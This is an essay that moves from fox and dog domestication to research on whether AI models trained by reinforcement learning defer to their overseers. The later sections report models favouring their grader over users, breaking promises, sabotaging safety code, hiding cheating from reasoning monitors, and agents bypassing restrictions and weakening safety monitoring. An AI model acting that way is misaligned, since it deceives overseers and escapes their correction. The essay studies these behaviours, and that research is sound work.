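A breeder can favour compliance where natural selection would not, by choosing which animals reproduce. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes in the Soviet Union for tameness alone. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the experiment, which Trut led after Belyaev's death. The experiment began with 30 males and 100 vixens, most from a fur farm in Estonia.

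Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. The team graded the foxes when they were seven or eight months old. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle put up with handling, and those at the top wagged their tails and whined at people. By the sixth generation some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team added an "elite" class for them. In the later years only 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females were allowed to breed. The team did not train the foxes and kept most of them in cages with only brief human contact, so that differences in tameness would come from their genes.

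Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, in Scientific American, reports that elite foxes made up 2% of the tame line in the sixth generation, 18% by the tenth, 35% by the twentieth, and 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

New combinations of existing genes can produce such rapid change without new mutations. The team crossed foxes, swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos, and estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes respond to people. Breeders predict the change in one generation by multiplying this share by the difference between the chosen parents' average and the population's. If tameness follows a bell curve, choosing the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females gives parents about 1.7 standard deviations above the population average, so their pups should be about 0.6 standard deviations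 above it. After five generations at this rate, the average fox would be tamer than about 99.9% of the founders.

The founders of Belyaev's experiment descended from farmed foxes, although popular accounts often describe them as wild. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces their ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Farmers there associated docility with fertility, and their foxes were unusually friendly. In 1928 one promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia, and Belyaev later favoured the calmest foxes he could find. Trut's article also states that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes.

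Belyaev had much less success with river otters that were not used to people. Trut reports that only eight of 50 wild-caught otters contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues add that the experiment was abandoned. The fox experiment therefore shows how quickly breeders can strengthen an existing tendency, but gives little evidence about whether they can create one.

Lord and colleagues also warn that in such a small population, chance alone could cause large genetic differences between selected and unselected foxes. Trut's team tried to limit this by bringing in foxes from commercial farms. Chance may explain some differences in coat colour, but it is a poor explanation for a decades-long rise in the one trait the team selected for. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in social development.

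Researchers disagree more sharply about the side effects of selecting for tameness. Belyaev believed that it also caused floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, traits known as the domestication syndrome. Lord and colleagues found that most of these traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports a reply by Zeder, who argues that finding the syndrome in the founders cannot show that it does not exist. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that skulls differ more between wild and farmed foxes than between selected and unselected farmed foxes. This suggests that much of the physical change came before Belyaev's selection.

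### Is a tame animal obedient?

The fox test included no instructions. A pup that approached the experimenter got food and company, and a tame pup wanted both. Trut describes pups snarling fiercely at one another as they competed for a person's attention. The experiment produced foxes that like people, but liking people is different from giving way to them when fox and person want different things.

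In some anecdotes, tame foxes are obedient as well as friendly. Nautilus' *How We Really Tamed the Dog* describes Pushinka, a tame fox who came when called and could go about the farm without a leash. But Pushinka lived in a house with Trut and had far more chance to learn than a caged fox. A better test would be to teach tame and ordinary foxes the same command, with the same amount of practice, and then call them away from food.

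Breeding could still make such training easier. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks old, while pups from the tame line begin at nine weeks or later, so they have longer to bond with people.

Dogs are a better case because people have bred many of them to herd, retrieve and guard under instruction. Yet their obedience also depends on what each dog learns. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reviews research on animals' use of human signals such as pointing, and concludes that an animal doesn't need domesticated ancestors to have this skill. Wolves, dolphins and seals with long and intensive experience of people can also use these signals well, while results for cats, horses and goats are inconclusive. Even so, following a signal to hidden food is not deference, because the animal wants the food.

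Training can also teach a dog to disobey a command when obeying would defeat the owner's purpose. A good guide dog, for example, refuses a command to walk into traffic. A breeder or trainer who scored only obedience to commands would count this refusal as a fault.

There is little evidence on whether tameness holds in new settings. The elite foxes were friendly to strangers, including an army general who visited one evening, so their tameness did not depend on knowing the person. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all eventually came back. Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild, so they may have returned because they were hungry. In dogs, the period for forming bonds with people closes when a puppy begins to fear unfamiliar things, and a puppy that meets no people before then often remains afraid of them. Breeding has made tameness likely in the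 surroundings where dogs usually grow up, but does not guarantee it everywhere.

### Breeding as a model of AI training

Yudkowsky has long used natural selection as a warning about AI. Selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception, and hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible. By analogy, training an AI hard on some objective may produce a capable system that does not pursue that objective.

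Paul Christiano replied, in a discussion from around 2018, that training a corrigible AI is less like natural selection than like breeding an animal for docility. Natural selection includes no check on how a creature will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Developers can train a model on cases where the intended goal and rival goals would lead to different actions, or where the model seems to be unobserved, and they can try to find out what it is thinking. Christiano also expected developers to use one AI system to help oversee the next, so that the overseer would never be far less capable than the model. He thought that docility seemed an easier target than devotion to a complicated goal, and that there was a reasonable chance people could already breed docile superhumans by fairly basic methods.

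In 2022 he made the claim more carefully. He thought humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He thought the breeding programme might not break down until far beyond present human abilities if the cleverest of the friendly humans kept running it. The foxes and dogs give some support to the claim about the present range. They provide no evidence about what lies beyond it, because no breeder has worked with animals more intelligent than people.

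Others added that a breeder can observe docility directly but can see an animal's genetic fitness only in its later descendants. They also noted that people often regard their own strongest traits as virtues. Altruistic people tend to want to be more altruistic, so humans bred for friendliness might choose to make themselves friendlier.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered with the example of a tiger's coat. The tiger's prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage produced an animal that is bright orange to human eyes. Selection constrains the traits it tests and leaves others free to change. A breeder has some protection from this because dogs and humans already have a stable set of traits, which change only a little with each generation. AI systems have no such familiar starting point. Even dog breeding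 has gone wrong this way, since pugs and bulldogs often have trouble breathing.

A critic of this reply pointed out that AI trainers have far more control than breeders. They can specify the right output for billions of inputs, and nobody could breed a dog to speak fluent English. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, which limits the forms that traits outside the test can take. Defenders of the tiger example answered that developers do not know which data would produce the values they want, and that the simplest function to fit their data may not be the one they intended. The critic accepted this, and their remaining disagreement was largely about how to explain the danger. The critic was also worried about AI systems training other AI systems on data that people have no time to inspect.

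Pugs illustrate the overseer's problem better than tigers do. Breeders selected for flat faces because people found them appealing. They got the faces they wanted, but the dogs' breathing suffered because they gave it less weight. An AI whose trainers reward pleasing answers could go wrong in the same way, however precisely the training works.

Gradient descent also does not have to wait for useful variants to appear, and a pretrained language model already has a concept of what its developers want, while nobody expects a dog's genes to encode such a concept. But making an AI like a dog might not be enough, because a superintelligent dog could be devoted to its owners and still replace them with ones who never tire of playing.

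### Is human learning a closer comparison?

Natural selection and AI training also differ in structure. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that genes specify a learner rather than its behaviour. Animals lose what they have learned when they die, and selection then makes one small change to the genes. If a human brain updates only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. In AI training, gradient descent instead changes the model directly, and the changes last.

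People acquired their values by learning, not directly from selection, so Pope thinks their indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence about whether AI systems will share our values. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, supports Carlsmith's point that early humans could not aim at genetic fitness without a concept of it. He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so reward cannot make people value something they never think about.

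In an earlier essay, Pope roughly estimated that predictions of an AI's values should give about 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to human evolution and the rest to other sources, including machine learning itself. He later shifted much of the weight towards machine learning. Evolution still shows that strong selection for a result can produce creatures that do not aim at it, so it seems too strong to say that evolution tells us nothing about AI. But Pope's argument does show that the example is weak evidence about AI training, which works so differently.

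Pope does not claim that human learning makes people want whatever rewarded them. People keep the values that earlier rewards helped to form, even when those values now prevent them from getting more reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they love. Someone who grew up loving dogs will probably still want dogs to exist after becoming much more powerful.

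This comparison gives more reason to hope for shared values than for deference. Children often grow up with values like their parents' and then use them to make their own decisions, against their parents' advice if necessary. As an example of shallow obedience, supporters of the comparison describe a boy who scowls as he agrees to tidy his room. His parents can guess that he is doing it for the promised snack and will stop once they can no longer reward or punish him. They can guess this because they know a lot about children, whereas developers have much less experience with AI models.

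Critics doubt that parents' skill explains much. Children share their parents' genes, usually grow up in similar surroundings, and imitate adults who are not trying to teach them anything. One critic guessed that paying parents to raise children who love the piano might increase the share who do from 3% to 35%, a large effect that would still fail in most families. Supporters accepted much of this but replied that developers also choose the AI's reward system and learning process, which parents cannot do for their children. This is an advantage only if developers know what their choices will lead to.

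### Domesticated does not mean safe

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued that competition would favour selfish AI systems, because natural selection tends to favour selfish creatures. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that the result depends on who does the selecting. People domesticate animals by controlling their reproduction, and have used that control to breed many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. Companies similarly decide which AI models to develop, copy and retire.

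Controlling reproduction does not guarantee a gentle result, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want and, as the pugs show, on what they overlook. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

They also consider deceptive alignment, in which an already selfish AI pretends to be docile to survive selection. Foxes could not do this, because a month-old pup does not know that its behaviour will decide whether it breeds. The humans in Christiano's imagined breeding programme would know, and those who wanted children would have a reason to act friendly whether or not they were. Selecting only on behaviour would favour people who were good at faking friendliness as well as those who were friendly.

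Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection risks circularity, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to produce. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument needs selection to be the source of that selfishness. The danger remains, though, because an AI could acquire a hidden aim in another way, such as from rough goals it learned early in training. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does not rule out such cases.

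They agree with Hendrycks that selection could act on AI systems that escape human control. Animals go feral when they regain control of their own reproduction, and AI systems that copied themselves without permission would do the same. If the copies varied and competed for computing power and money, selection would favour those that spread fastest, whether or not they were docile.

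## Do models trained by gradient descent defer to their overseers?

Experiments suggest that some training makes a model's good behaviour depend on what it predicts will earn a high score. Researchers copy a model, teach each copy something different about who wants what, and compare the results. Being able to copy the model makes this easier than testing whether a tame fox would obey a command it disliked, which nobody did.

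### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models serve their users or their grader by changing what the models believed each preferred in trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks around text. One copy of a model learned that its grader preferred double marks and its users preferred single ones, while another copy learned the reverse.

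To instil these beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned each copy on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and academic papers that treated the preferences as established facts. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did this instead of simply stating the preferences in a prompt because a model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised one such prompt as a test and chose the users' style for that reason.

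The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

$R$ is the fraction of a copy's programs that have the feature $f$, and the other party always wants the opposite of what the grader wants. If the first copy uses double marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that used double marks at the same rate whatever either party wanted would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its users would have a negative gap.

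The method needs two parties in conflict because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's preference and models inferred what the others wanted. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please.

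### The grader's growing influence

The researchers then tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve the model's abilities. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training, and none of those tested had received safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other parties against each other, how strongly the checkpoints favoured one over the other changed comparatively little.

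Another experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task turned out to require the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
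|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did under either belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports a similar result for a test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

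Some checkpoints also favoured the grader without any invented documents. In one example, chosen for its clarity, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

All the checkpoints came from a single run, so further training must have caused the change, but the study doesn't separate the effects of the reward, the tasks and the optimiser. The reward is the most likely cause, because the change was specific to the grader. Results from models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit their rewards partly support this. That training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly.

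A model can exploit a reward without seeking it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points. It got a high score in an unintended way but had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might decide not to rig a program's tests only because it expects a grader to notice. That model behaves as its developers intended without deferring to them.

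The o3 result may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may require longer training, a more capable model or more exploitable graders. Safety training could also have changed o3 before its release.

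### Why varied training favours general strategies

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

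A much simpler setup than theirs shows why. Suppose training includes $k$ kinds of task. On each kind, the model can either use a local method that works only there or work out what the grader wants and do that. Either approach earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Let $p$ be the share of answers that use the local method, $q$ the share produced by working out what the grader wants, and $\bar r$ the average reward.

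The basic form of reinforcement learning strengthens a strategy in proportion to how often the model uses it and how far its reward exceeds the average. Each local method gets stronger only on its own kind of task. If reasoning about the grader uses the same parameters everywhere, practice on any task strengthens it for all of them. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and an equal batch of every kind of task in each round, the balance between the two changes at the rate

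$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{q} = \eta\,(1-\bar r)\,(p - kq)$$

Suppose the local methods start at $p = 10\%$ and reasoning about the grader starts at $q = 0.1\%$. With $k = 10$ kinds of task, $p$ is larger than $kq$, so the local methods extend their lead. With 1,000 kinds, $kq$ is larger, so reasoning about the grader gains on them. The two quantities are equal at 100 kinds. If total training stays the same, each new kind of task leaves less practice for every local method but the same amount for the general strategy.

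*Physics of RL* found a similar boundary in an earlier toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied training had to be for it to take over, and the boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related equation for how a language model's answers compete. The equation has the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the mix of types in a population.

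Variety does not favour reward-seeking over deference, though, because "do what the user asks" is a general strategy too. If both strategies always earn the same reward, whichever is more common at the start extends its lead, so the model's earlier training matters a great deal. Any tasks where the grader rewards something the user did not ask for favour reward-seeking, and these tasks become more important as the model improves. On tasks that the model nearly always gets right, $1-\bar r$ is close to zero, so they barely affect the balance between the two strategies. Tasks on which the strategies disagree can continue to shift that balance, even if they are a small part of training.

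The model also gives a single general strategy too large an advantage. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly selects among strategies already in the pretraining data, and that it can select different ones for different problems. A trained model might therefore defer on some kinds of task and seek reward on others.

When several strategies earn the same reward, chance can decide between them. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model score its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and then trained it on those scores. Zhong repeated this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one became a loyal supporter of the Party, and another praised its own answers as perfect examination essays. This was a toy project, and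 few developers would let a model choose its own reward, but it shows how much the result can depend on the random seed when the reward doesn't constrain it.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the cases it was trained on. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. One such answer was that AI should rule over humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

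Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect more reliably in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were harmful, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The same group later investigated why the models did not learn the narrower rule "give bad medical advice", which fits the training cases just as well.

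The narrow rule was within the models' reach. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found it by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** When both changes to the model had the same size, the general one gave a lower loss on the bad medical advice.
- **Stability.** When they added random noise to both changes, the general one kept its low loss for longer.
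- **Influence on ordinary text.** The general change had a larger effect on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data, which suggests that pretraining had already made this direction important.

The first result resembles gradient descent's tendency to make small changes in a linear model. Suppose a medical question has the features (3, 1), where the first stands for "a request for advice" and the second for "about medicine". A money question has the features (3, 0). Training requires an output of 10 on the medical question, where a higher output means worse advice. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the weights (3, 1), which also give an output of 9 on the money question. The weights (0, 10) would fit equally well and leave the advice about money unchanged, but they are about three times as far from zero.

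The models only imitated examples, so reward cannot explain why they learned one solution rather than the other. The examples cannot explain it either, because both solutions fit them. The cause must be how the pretrained model maps parameters to behaviour, gradient descent, or both. Pretraining text probably links different kinds of bad advice to one sort of character, so adopting that character takes a smaller change than learning to give bad advice only about medicine.

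Training a model on one trait can change others, and few people can predict which. A research group trained models to have more or less of each of 24 traits, measured the effect on all 24, and invited others to forecast the results. megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* that the best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.3 with the measured effects, out of a possible 0.85 or so. Theories based on human psychology did as well as any. An overseer who trains a model on one aspect of deference can't assume that the model will acquire the others.

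### Changing the instruction but not the answer

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but this time the user asked for the flaws and explained that they were for a class on computer security. The model was therefore obeying the user when it wrote flawed code, and it did not become broadly harmful.

Researchers have since developed this into inoculation prompting, a technique in which they instruct the model to do the unwanted thing during training and remove the instruction afterwards. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

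The gradient of the loss helps explain this. If a model would write a flawed program 1% of the time without being told to, each flawed training example produces a large gradient. If an instruction raises that probability to 90%, the gradient is about a tenth as large, because the flawed program is already likely. What the model does learn can also depend on the instruction being present.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested inoculation in reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversations, but not on agentic tasks. Inoculation, which meant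 telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on nearly every task.

The grader rewarded the same tricks with and without the instruction, so the difference came from the context, not from the reward or the optimiser. This is encouraging for deference because it suggests that a model can learn to exploit a faulty grader without learning to disregard its overseers in general. But the technique requires developers to know in advance what the model might do wrong, and it doesn't stop the model from cheating. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that inoculation can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

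### Penalising what the overseer can see

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which overseers can use to notice cheating but can also penalise. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for exploiting the reward was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

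Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If total cheating rose in the same proportion as the signs in the solutions, cheating that the model did not mention became about four times as common, while cheating that it did mention fell by only about a tenth.

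In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model continued to mention its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the reward caused the difference. The penalty acted on what was visible, as breeders did when they selected pugs for their faces, and a model that cheats without mentioning it satisfies such a penalty as well as one that doesn't cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

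A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when it is left alone. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, monitoring of the model's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Can training make models more deferential?

Developers can also reward deference directly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, corrigibility and other good traits, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this with open models and its own training data. In GPT-OSS-20B, 100 steps of GRPO improved these traits on subjects outside the training set. The model also became better at resisting prompts to play a harmful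 character.

The same method had much weaker effects on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough to improve these models, or that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations concern how well the data suited the starting model, not the optimiser. A reward-seeker could also learn to act corrigibly wherever it expects a grader to check for it. Measuring the grader gap before and after this training would help show whether the models had become more deferential or only better at recognising what these tests reward.

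Outside such tests, some agents have failed to defer. In 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems or bypassed restrictions, often while trying to complete assigned tasks. OpenAI described agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Training could produce this behaviour if it rewards finishing a task more reliably than stopping to ask, but the incidents were not controlled experiments, and other explanations are possible.

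### Would an evolution strategy change the result?

No published study appears to have repeated any of these experiments with an evolution strategy. The nearest evidence is that Qiu and colleagues found less reward hacking with their evolution strategy than with GRPO, but this is little evidence about whether a model is motivated by its grader's opinion.

In theory, an evolution strategy with small enough noise increases the same average reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, so a flawed grader should favour reward-seeking under either method. With larger noise, the strategy also favours solutions that still work after random changes to the weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that general misbehaviour was more stable under such changes than narrow misbehaviour, so an evolution strategy might produce emergent misalignment even more readily than gradient descent does. Larger noise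 would also favour a habit of following instructions if that habit were stable.

Researchers could compare the two methods directly by training one copy of an open model with GRPO and another with an evolution strategy, on the same programming tasks and with a grader that sometimes rewards rigged tests. Once both copies earned the same average reward, the researchers could give the copies opposite beliefs about the grader and the users, as Højmark and colleagues did, and compare the grader gaps. They would need several seeds for each method and a third group of copies with random weight changes as large as those the evolution strategy makes, because drift alone might weaken a model's habits or its ability to act on what it has learned about the grader.
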